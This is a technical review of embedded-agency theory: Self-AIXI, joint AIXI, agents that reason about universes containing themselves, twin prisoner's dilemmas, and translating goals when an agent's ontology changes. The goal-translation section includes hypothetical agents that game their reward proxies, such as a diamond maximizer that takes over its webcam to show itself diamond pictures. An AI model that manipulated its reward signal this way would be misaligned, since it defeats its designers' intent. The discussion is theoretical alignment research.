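Fallenstein and her co-authors proved that reflective oracles exist. If AIXI's hypotheses include programs with access to such an oracle, AIXI is itself one of those programs, and worlds that contain AIXI-like agents get a probability above zero. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later found a reflective oracle that a computer can approximate ever more closely, though it cannot determine how close the approximation is. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach underappreciated because this result suggests a better way to approximate AIXI than any demonstrated for the original.

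Some programs run for ever without producing an output, but a reflective oracle has to treat them as though they output something. It can assign their missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily, so the agent's predictions depend partly on a choice that is unrelated to how simple or plausible the programs are.

### Self-AIXI

An agent with a reflective oracle can have true beliefs about a world full of agents like itself and still plan as AIXI does, by assuming that it will make the best choice at every future step. *Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its future choices instead. It has one set of weighted hypotheses about its environment, ξ, and another about its own policy, ζ. After a history *h* it chooses:

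$$a = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

*Q* is the reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. So the agent looks for the best next action, taking its predicted later behaviour as given.

An agent that plans only one step ahead can come to plan further ahead through its self-model, ζ. At first ζ has learned little, and the agent's choices are only slightly better than those ζ would have predicted. As these choices enter the agent's history, ζ learns to predict them. The agent then plans one step ahead while predicting that its future self will do the same, which amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan like this too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

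Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. They didn't show that a suitable set of policies exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* and Meulemans and colleagues independently used reflective oracles to supply one.

Another assumption, which has held up less well, is roughly that the agent's predictions of its own behaviour fall not much further short of optimal after an unusual action than after a usual one. This can fail. Suppose a robot running Self-AIXI always takes the left corridor, for a reward of 1. The right corridor leads to a locked door with a reward of 10 behind it. The robot knows the code and would enter it if it ever stood at the door, but it has no record of how it behaves there, and its self-model gives only a 5% chance that it would enter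 the code. It therefore values the right corridor at 0.5 and goes left, so it never finds out that its self-model is wrong. With the same rewards and the same beliefs about the building, AIXI would value the right corridor at 10. If only the reward behind the door were changed, it would have to be more than 20 for Self-AIXI to go right.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds for every reasonable set of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. They constructed a computable environment and chose the universal machine used to measure program simplicity so that Self-AIXI never settles on the best policy, even though it has a grain of truth. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

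*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) criticises the assumptions in the original proof and proposes adding epsilon-exploration as a repair. For example, an agent with two actions that picks at random 10% of the time would still take its preferred action 95% of the time. The paper then proves that the agent's policy becomes close to optimal in the long run. With this exploration, the robot in the corridor would eventually turn right and learn how it behaves at the door, but it would also eventually try the anvil.

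### Joint AIXI and the echo

Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment have nothing to do with each other. What it learns about one tells it nothing about the other. *Joint AIXI*, the agent that Wyeth and Hutter analysed, drops this assumption by using one set of hypotheses for everything. Each hypothesis νᵢ is a program that generates the whole interleaved sequence of actions and percepts, with a weight *w*ᵢ. To predict the next percept *e* after the history *h* and the action *a*, the agent computes:

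$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(h a e)}{\sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(h a)}$$

The agent treats its own actions as data, so a program that predicted the last action well gains weight and has more influence on what the agent expects to happen next.

Wyeth and Hutter studied this in a very simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same digit as its reward. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI fails to learn this rule. The probability it assigns to the reward matching the action at every step so far shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's corresponding probability never falls below some fixed positive number, because one of its hypotheses is that the world repeats whatever the agent does, and that hypothesis doesn't have to predict the actions.

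One of joint AIXI's hypotheses is a program that tosses a fair coin for each action and then repeats the result. But each toss halves its weight compared with a program that predicted the action with certainty. An adversary who knows the weights can choose actions that favour programs that predict actions well but predict what comes next poorly.

Normalizing the model's probabilities removes the problem. As with AIXI, some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1. Normalizing divides each probability by their total. If the model gives 0.6 to the right digit, 0.1 to the wrong digit and 0.3 to no output, dividing by 0.7 gives the two digits probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized model learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions.

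Normalization also shows why the original model failed. The normalized model learns the echo on the same sequence of actions where the original did not, so the original's missing probability can't have gone to the wrong digit. It must have gone to programs that produce the action and then stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret missing probability as the chance of death. Under that interpretation, joint AIXI predicts the echo well enough but keeps expecting to die before the echo arrives. Normalizing removes that expectation, along with the agent's only way to represent its own death.

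Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its set of hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. But the bad sequence has to be uncomputable. If the agent settled on always outputting 1, which is the best policy in this world, the model would learn to predict the endless row of 1s. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would find that policy, or that it would ever choose the bad sequence.

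Whether the positive result extends to worlds that involve chance is also an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does. They also describe a variant that judges each program only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. Up to a constant factor, this variant gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI does, so the echo can't defeat it. But it no longer treats past actions as evidence about which program is right.

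### Universes instead of environments

Meulemans and his co-authors chose to keep the evidence from actions and find out what it does. Their agents have hypotheses about *universes*. A universe, λ, is a single probability rule for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and it has two parts:

$$\lambda(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \underbrace{\lambda(a_k \mid h_k)}_{\text{agent}}\; \underbrace{\lambda(e_k \mid h_k, a_k)}_{\text{environment}}$$

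Here *h*ₖ is the history before step *k*. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, so it doesn't know exactly which policy it is running. Averaging the "agent" part over all the universes it considers gives its self-model, and averaging the "environment" part gives its model of everything else.

When such an agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it was likely to take that action. Suppose a robot is about to play a game with another robot, and each can cooperate or defect. The first robot considers four universes and gives them these weights:

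| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot cooperates** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **This robot defects** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Before it considers its own move, the robot thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If it considers cooperating, only the top row is left, and the chance that the other cooperates rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If it considers defecting, that chance falls to 20%. Neither robot influences the other in any of the four universes. The robot's move is evidence about the other's because the robot thinks they are probably alike. Perhaps they came from the same factory, or the same task shaped them both.

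If all four weights were 0.25, the robot's move would tell it nothing about the other's. Meulemans and his co-authors measure the link within each universe by comparing the universe's weight with the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent:

$$S(\lambda) = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\text{policy})\, w(\text{environment})}$$

For the universe in which both robots cooperate, this is the logarithm of 0.4/(0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. They proved that if *S* is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic one. So including the agent in its own hypotheses changes its behaviour only if its beliefs about itself are connected to its beliefs about other things.

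Meulemans and colleagues proved that an agent that prefers short programs always links policies with environments, whichever programming language is used to measure their length, and that some of these links are arbitrarily strong. For example, a universe with two copies of one agent is shorter to describe than a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity, because a program can describe the agent once and run it twice. The theorem doesn't determine how strong the link should be in any particular game.

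### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, an agent plays a single round against a copy of itself. Both move at once, and each cares only about its own payoff. With a common choice of numbers, the agent receives:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the twin makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth 3*p*. Defecting pays 1 if the twin matches it and 5 if it doesn't, so it is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when:

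$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

The robot with the four universes had a *p* of 0.8. It expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Now suppose an agent treats the twin's move as independent of its own and thinks the twin will cooperate with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. The agent would cooperate only if it got a bonus of more than 1 + *q* for doing so, and 1 + *q* is between 1 and 2 points in a game where the highest payoff is 5.

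The two agents have the same payoffs but make opposite choices. They differ only in whether their models connect their own choice with their twin's. Neither agent cares about its twin or counts the twin as part of itself. A modest bonus also reverses the choice, so the example shows that a self-model can change what an agent chooses, but not that it can do more than a reward can.

### Learning that one has a twin

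The calculation above takes *p* as given. Meulemans and his co-authors also worked out how two identical agents could discover that they are alike. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other follows an unrelated policy. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rule simplifies to cooperating once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

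Suppose α is 0.1. Both agents defect in the first round, because a 10% chance isn't enough. But they have now made the same move, which a copy was certain to do and an unrelated policy was not. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated policy would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the other agent is a copy is then:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\, m}$$

If *m* halves with each round, this rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. Both agents defect for four rounds and then cooperate forever.

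The result depends heavily on the agents' initial beliefs. If they start out believing that a fifth of unrelated policies always defect, *m* can never fall below 0.2, the probability of a copy never rises above about 36%, and the same two agents defect forever.

These are two examples of a general theorem about repeated games in which every player sees every move. Players are in a *subjective embedded equilibrium* when each one's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are connected with other players' actions, and those beliefs correctly predict how the game will go. In an approximate equilibrium, the predictions may be off by up to ε. Meulemans and his co-authors proved that for any ε above zero, the players reach an approximate equilibrium after some finite time, with probability greater than 1 − ε.

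The theorem has two conditions. First, each player must give every possible history a probability above zero, which avoids the division by zero that arises when an agent is certain of its own choice. Second, each player must have a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true universe some probability. This is a stricter condition here than it is for AIXI, because the true universe includes the player, whose policy depends on its beliefs. Changing the player's initial beliefs would therefore change which universe is the true one.

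To show that agents can meet this condition, the team extended reflective oracles to universes. They also built an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions and doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never finish. But a program can consult it only a limited number of times per step, so agents that use it can't plan infinitely far ahead.

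Agents in equilibrium can still behave badly. Their beliefs have to be right about what happens, but not about the actions they never take. An agent convinced that any change in its routine would be disastrous never tries one, so it never learns otherwise. Meulemans and his co-authors proved that when players cannot see everything and have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. The concept therefore rules out very little unless something else constrains what the agents believe. Connected beliefs may even worsen the problem of untested beliefs, because an agent that has them can take its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

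Cooperation doesn't require the agent to be part of its own model, either. In the same setting, a dualistic agent can believe that the world copies its moves, so that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and his co-authors showed that such agents also learn to cooperate if they begin with enough confidence in this hypothesis. Their belief about causes is false, but it never leads to a wrong prediction. Embedding gives the agent a reason to expect the connection, since a preference for simple universes gives more weight to those in which the players are twins, while a dualistic agent's designer has to build in the hypothesis that the world copies it.

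### Is one's own choice evidence?

An agent that cooperates with its twin for these reasons follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. A causal agent treats its choice as an intervention from outside, so it learns about the world from its percepts but not from its own actions.

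A causal decision theorist would object that the agent can't change the twin's move, because the twin has its own body and circuits. By defecting, the agent gets 2 more if the twin cooperates and 1 more if the twin defects. (Averaging these gains gives the 1 + *q* of the earlier calculation.) Someone who could see the twin's move would advise the agent to defect in either case. On this view, an agent that cooperates gives up money to get evidence that the twin cooperates, without having any effect on what the twin does.

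An evidential agent can reject a good option because choosing it would be evidence of something bad. For example, a robot might refuse to go right because going right would be a sign of cosmic-ray damage. This example supports causal decision theory, since going left would not repair any damage. The agents trapped in their routines reject good options in much the same way.

Meulemans and his co-authors reply that causal decision theory is right for an agent that is separate from the world it models, but that an embedded agent isn't separate. Its deliberation is one of the processes in the universe, and nothing outside the universe sets its action. An agent that assumes otherwise ignores evidence, and its predictions get worse. For example, the agent with *q* = 0.5 expects to get 5 half the time if it defects against its exact copy, but it will never get 5.

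Evidential twins also end up with 3 each, and causal twins with 1. The causal theorist can answer that each evidential twin got 3 only because its opponent cooperated, and would have received 5 by defecting alone. But if the twins are exact copies running a deterministic program on the same inputs, one of them can't defect alone. So the disagreement is about what "would have" means when a program's output is already settled, and the five-and-ten problem arises from the same difficulty.

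Under a third proposal, *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its program everywhere the program runs. This works well in the twins case, but nobody has defined precisely what it means for a deterministic program to have had a different output. Meulemans and his co-authors avoid that question by making the agent uncertain about which program it is.

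Their argument for evidential decision theory is weaker than their theorems. They give two reasons for building on it. The first is that it opens up ways to cooperate, which won't persuade anyone who thinks that cooperating with the twin is a mistake. The second is that current AI models also estimate how likely one thing is given another, and can't easily represent an intervention. This makes the theory more relevant to those models, but doesn't show that it is the right account of rational choice. The theorems hold either way, because they describe what agents of this kind will do.

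### Unbounded agents and real ones

No machine could run the agents that these theorems describe. The universal agents in Meulemans et al.'s theory are uncomputable, and to have a grain of truth they must consider uncomputable worlds too. A practical version would probably lose the grain of truth, and with it the guarantee that its predictions become correct. Meulemans et al. don't know whether its performance would then get slightly worse or collapse.

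They do see a resemblance to today's large neural networks, many of which learn to predict sequences that mix their own outputs with what they observe. But an agent in the theory starts with a belief about every possible universe and updates it exactly, over one uninterrupted lifetime. A neural network learns by small adjustments from batches of separate episodes, and it is not yet known whether this can produce the same foresight.

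*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* starts instead with an agent of limited size. The agent is one of many identical processes that make up its environment, each acting on a finite part of the world. If the environment is unbounded, it has room for an agent of any finite size. The universal agents have no size limit, which is why Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how even the version with a reflective oracle would treat improvements to itself. Meulemans et al. also leave open how an embedded agent could safely rewrite its own decision procedure or goals.

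Their agents are also less embedded than the name suggests. In their theory, a universe still produces alternating actions and percepts in a fixed code, so the agent can't revise its view of which events are its own actions. Like AIXI, these agents have difficulty representing a world that continues after the robot has broken, though Orseau and Ring could easily describe such a world.

In this theory, agents can predict one another consistently only if they all consult the same oracle, whose answers already take all of them into account. Two robots from different manufacturers that meet in a corridor share no such oracle, so each has to guess what the other will do from what it can see.

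## What happens to a goal when the agent's ontology changes

The agents in these theorems mostly try to collect rewards, and a total of rewards means the same thing whatever the agent learns about its world. A goal about the world itself may not keep its meaning. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its ontology, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function takes a description of moving atoms and returns a number. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, the states it has to compare may not mention atoms, which would leave the utility function without an input.

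The value of the new states is undefined, not zero, so the agent can't compare two plans until something supplies values. *Ontological crisis in humans*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a robot that collects spare change around a house and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster "upgrades" its model to particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so when it receives particles, it raises an error that crashes the robot. The robot's predictions may now be much better, but it can't use them to choose anything.

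*Ontology identification*, a reference article on AI alignment, argues that a realistic agent would probably run into this problem long before a revolution in physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent the things its goal is about.

### Matching two models by their predictions

De Blanc looked for a procedure that would translate the old utility function automatically. The procedure works on *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent sends a motor symbol, such as "left". The model moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend on the previous state and the motor symbol. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

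A few matrices describe such a model completely. Each motor symbol *x* has a matrix *T*ˣ, in which each state's column lists the probabilities of the next state. Another matrix, *A*, lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in each state's column. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation is a matrix φ with one column for each *new* state. The column lists the probabilities that this state corresponds to each of the old states. The value of a new state *s* is then a weighted average of the old values:

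$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

where *r* runs over the old states.

The method finds φ from the structure of the two models, ignoring the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should pair their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, the pairing should be nearly one to one. The method also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. It then checks how well each model can simulate the other. For example, it translates a state of the new model into the old model, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, this result is close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

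De Blanc measured closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the average extra surprise, in bits, of somebody who expects *q* when outcomes actually follow *p*. Suppose the new model is certain that an action leads to square 3. If the translated prediction gives square 3 a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit. At 1/4 it is 2 bits, and at zero it is infinite. For two matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns. It chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

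$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The first two terms test how well the old model can stand in for the new one, and the last two test the reverse. (The sensor terms here follow the paper's verbal description. Its printed formula has an extra factor in each, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply.)

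### A corridor with an extra square

In the paper's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two middle squares look alike. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

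De Blanc thought the agent should go to the right end of the longer corridor. Stopping one step short seemed to him just about defensible, and any other answer wrong. A hill-climbing program, which starts from random numbers and keeps whichever small changes improve the score, searched for the two maps. In the best result of ten runs, φ matches the two leftmost squares of the new corridor to the two leftmost of the old one, and does the same for the two rightmost. It maps the new middle square to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496.

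The table shows what this does to two goals, each of which gave a value of 1 to one old square and 0 to the rest. The paper discusses only the first:

| Old goal | New square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over unchanged. The goal of standing on the second square from the left gets spread over more than one square, with about half the value going to the new middle square. This split is reasonable because the second square from the left in a corridor of four is also the third from the right. In a corridor of five, these are different squares, and nothing in the old goal determines which description mattered.

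The right end fares better because it has its own sensor reading, so a map that confused it with another square would get a heavy penalty. The middle squares have no unique reading, and the agent tells them apart only by how many steps they are from an end.

The spread can change what the agent does. Suppose each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.6 and the agent wants the second square from the left. In the old corridor, an agent one square to the right of that square would move, because it would lose 0.6 and gain 1. On the middle square of the new corridor, it would gain only 0.497 by moving, so it stays, even though nobody edited its goal. An engineer could have produced the same behaviour by adding a reward of 0.5 for the middle square, so the example doesn't show that the change of units did anything a modest change of reward couldn't.

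De Blanc says that translating a state from either model into the other and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the recovery of the new middle square. According to the published matrices, translating that square into the other model and back returns the same square with a probability of only 0.28, and each of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.36.

The search also settled on different solutions in different runs. Two robots that started with the same goal and made the same discovery could end up with different new goals because their searches started from different random numbers. The paper describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. If an office robot tracked twenty objects, each in one of ten places, its ontology would have 10²⁰ states, and φ would need a column for each.

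Another limit, which matters more for an agent's model of itself, is that the method treats the motor and sensor symbols as fixed properties of the agent's body. The agent can redescribe everything beyond those symbols, but the symbols have to stay fixed because they are all that the two models are sure to have in common. If somebody replaced the robot's camera, the two sets of sensor predictions would no longer be comparable.

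### When the revised item is the agent

According to *Ontological crisis in humans*, people's everyday models of the world include the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic kinds of thing. A person can be selfish by treating the object labelled "SELF" differently from the others. An AI that modelled the world as particles would have no such label, so it would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

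Suppose a robot's goal is "I stay charged", and it learns that a second body in the building runs the same program with the same memories. An outside observer would distinguish four cases: both bodies are charged, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The goal is met in the first case and unmet in the last. In the other two, whether it is met depends on whether "I" means one of the bodies or the program that runs in both.

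De Blanc's method would settle this in a way that nobody chose. The new model must predict the readings of the robot's battery gauge, so its states have to include which body the gauge belongs to. The translation would then tie the goal to the gauge, and the goal would become "the body that feeds my gauge stays charged". The designer may have wanted that, but the old goal fits the gauge, the body and the program equally well, because the three always went together while there was only one body.

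If only one charger is free and the second body's battery is nearly flat, a robot whose goal covers only its own body plugs itself in, while a robot whose goal covers both may let the second body use the charger. The two robots would also disagree about a plan that risked one body to save the other.

This is better evidence than the corridor that a change of units can matter, because the behaviour reverses while the sentence "I stay charged" stays the same. A sceptic can still say that assigning any values to the mixed cases creates a new goal.

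### Goals that need no translation

Designers can avoid an ontological crisis by defining the agent's goal over percepts, as AIXI does. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

*Ontology identification* illustrates the problem using the example of an agent with unlimited computing power that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But if the agent's goal is specified as seeing pictures of diamonds, it can build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it those pictures.

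A programmer also can't tell an agent like AIXI to count the diamonds in its own hypotheses, because these can be programs of any kind. One might predict the webcam's next reading by simulating a whole universe in which an advanced civilisation works it out. To find the diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe and then the thoughts of its inhabitants, and this would work only if they had counted the diamonds outside their universe. The article suggests restricting the agent to hypotheses in a richer language of objects and causes, so that a program could search each new model for things that look like diamond.

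A second option is for the agent to keep using its original ontology. For example, programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei might represent each carbon atom by the number 6, write a utility function that counts 6s bonded to four other 6s, and let the agent consider only universes made of classical atoms. If the agent then sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest classical explanation is that it is watching the output of an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer. According to the article, it isn't obvious what this agent would do, but it would have no reason to make anything we would recognise as diamond.

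The article also points out that an agent that gives no probability to universes made of quarks would behave exactly the same way here as one that believes in them but gives them all the same utility, whatever happens in them. Suppose the second agent is 99.9% sure that it lives in a quark universe. Nothing it does there affects its utility, so it bases every choice on the remaining 0.1% of possibilities, just as it would if it ruled out quarks altogether.

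One of the two agents differs from an ordinary diamond maximizer in having a restricted ontology, and the other in having a utility function that is flat over almost everything it believes in. No behavioural test could distinguish these two changes.

People seem to use a third approach. As *Ontological crisis in humans* describes it, we keep our everyday ontology and values, and use physics only when it improves a particular prediction. We can therefore use modern physics without deciding which patterns of particles count as pain or as oneself. The post expresses doubt that this will keep working if people have many copies or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries between individuals. A commenter worries that uploading human minds into computers could cause a crisis for anyone who wants to weigh everyone's views equally.

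Another commenter defends high-level values by arguing that they are already about the real world. One process turns the world into a person's mental map, and a second turns the map into a judgement of value, so together they turn states of the world into judgements. But the first process makes mistakes. If a robot's map-making process mistakes a painting of a can for a real can, the combined process also assigns value to the painting, unless somebody decides which of its outputs are errors.

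An artificial agent could also model the world at several levels at once, thinking about an aeroplane's wings for aerodynamics and its atoms for chemistry. *Ontology identification* describes this as the realistic design for a diamond maximizer, but reports that no proposal was known for how probabilities should work across such levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

### Deciding what inherits the value

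If translation is unavoidable, the agent needs a rule for it. *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online reference wiki Arbital, proposes that when something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value that other thing in the same way. In the article's example, a species that values warmth for its own sake discovers that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair because physics contains no basic ingredient called heat. The article recommends that they go on valuing heat, which is still present in warm water, and learn to associate the feeling of warmth with moving particles.

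The default is harder to apply when one old category turns out to cover two things. If the species had always counted the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth, physics would show that they are different. The species might go on valuing both, or the discovery might change how it felt about one of them. An agent that finds it has copies has a similar problem, because "I" could have referred to any of several things.

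Sometimes the old goal also includes a mistaken theory. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had concluded that this fluid made warmth good. After the discovery, it could look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the original feeling about warmth and rescuing that instead. To do this, a programmed agent would need a record of why it has its goal, since its utility function may mention only caloric.

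*Ontology identification* shows that choosing how to apply a goal in a new ontology involves values as well as facts. Once a diamond maximizer learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. The article compares this to deciding whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. A complete account of the chimpanzee's brain wouldn't settle how much we should care about the chimpanzee. The agent could ask its programmers, but its goal would then have to include a definition of "programmer", which may also fail when the ontology changes.

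Arbital's own article raises the main objection to rescuing. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that cared about moving particles, and neither would want to become the other. A confused agent therefore can't use consistency to choose between them. The article appeals to the intuition that it seems unreasonable to end up caring about nothing because the universe doesn't match one's first picture of it. That may persuade people, who still have the feelings that gave rise to their values, but a robot whose utility function has just stopped working may have no such feelings.

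*Ontological crisis in humans* casts more doubt on whether there is anything to rescue. Evolution assembled our everyday models piecemeal, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike moral arbitrariness.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Economists have a more exact theory of a related problem, in which an agent learns of possibilities it had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, define the agent's possible states by specifying the consequence of every act. If a robot can search or wait, and each act results in either a can or no can, there are four states. If the robot discovers a third consequence, such as a broken gripper, there are nine. If it instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits into two.

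Karni and Vierø assume that the agent's ranking of gambles over the old consequences stays the same, and that a discovery doesn't affect its preferences where only the old states matter. Together with the standard assumptions about rational choice, these imply that the old consequences keep their utilities and that the old states *s* and *s*′ keep their relative probabilities after a new consequence appears:

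$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')}$$

Under "reverse Bayesianism", an agent that discovers new possibilities lowers the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. The name comes from the contrast with ordinary Bayesian learning, where evidence rules out some possibilities and the rest gain probability in proportion. For example, suppose an agent gives two states probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it then gives a newly discovered state 25%, the old ones fall to 45% and 30%. The theory doesn't determine the 25%, but Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either.

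Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose an easy film, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You become more confident that the film is a thriller, so the ratio changes.

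A defender of the rule could divide this into two steps, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratio and then an ordinary inference that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson find the division artificial because nothing happens between the steps to prompt the inference. In their view, growing awareness replaces the whole space of possibilities, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. They accept the rule when the discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities being compared.

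What an agent learns about itself is often relevant to its beliefs about its surroundings. Suppose a robot thinks it is equally likely to be in an office or a warehouse, and then learns that machines like it can have copies. If it also knows that warehouses buy robots in fleets, it has reason to think it is more likely to be in a warehouse.

The theory has a more basic limit for goals, because it preserves the old utilities by assuming that the old consequences still exist. That is reasonable when a robot adds "broken gripper" to its list of consequences. It doesn't help the agent whose model no longer contains atoms, or the robot whose single consequence "I stay charged" has split into several. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed a discovery to rule out some of the old states, but ruling out a state is different from finding that the terms of the goal no longer apply.

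Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given but defend a principle about preferences. If you expect only to become more aware between now and some later time, you shouldn't expect your preference between two actions to have changed by then. Someone who prefers the beach to staying at home, but expects to prefer home once they are aware of more kinds of weather, would pay now to stop their better-informed self from choosing, which seems irrational.

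The principle excludes experiences that transform a person's fundamental values, because they do more than increase awareness. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that taking hallucinogenic drugs might be such an experience, and that the person might, metaphorically, no longer be the same person afterwards. The principle applies to a robot that discovers it has copies only if the discovery leaves its values unchanged, which depends on what its goal meant by "I".

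## Formal definitions of where an agent ends

A robot whose goal is "I stay charged" needs some account of what "I" includes, and so does anyone studying it. Theorists have proposed several formal ways to separate an agent from everything else. These are easiest to compare on a simpler system, such as a thermostat with a sensor that measures room temperature and a circuit that turns on a heater when the reading is low.

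### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside in a statistical sense. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* writes this as:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

Here μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and *b* for the blanket. In the article's examples, sensory receptors and muscles separate a brain from external objects, and the cell membrane helps separate a bacillus from its surroundings.

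The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical inference. According to *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), the blanket of a set of variables consists of their direct causes, their direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects.

For the thermostat, arrows run from the room's present temperature to the sensor reading, then to the circuit, the heater and the room's later temperature. Another arrow runs from the present temperature to the later one. Suppose a button downstairs can also turn on the heater. The circuit's blanket then consists of the sensor reading, the heater and the button. The button is included because it carries information about the circuit. If the heater is on and nobody has pressed the button, the circuit must have switched it on.

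The blanket depends on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out the heater, the arrows from the circuit and the button lead straight to the room's later temperature. The circuit's blanket then consists of the sensor reading, the button, and the room's current and later temperatures. Leaving out the heater therefore brings the room's temperature into the blanket, although the thermostat itself is unchanged.

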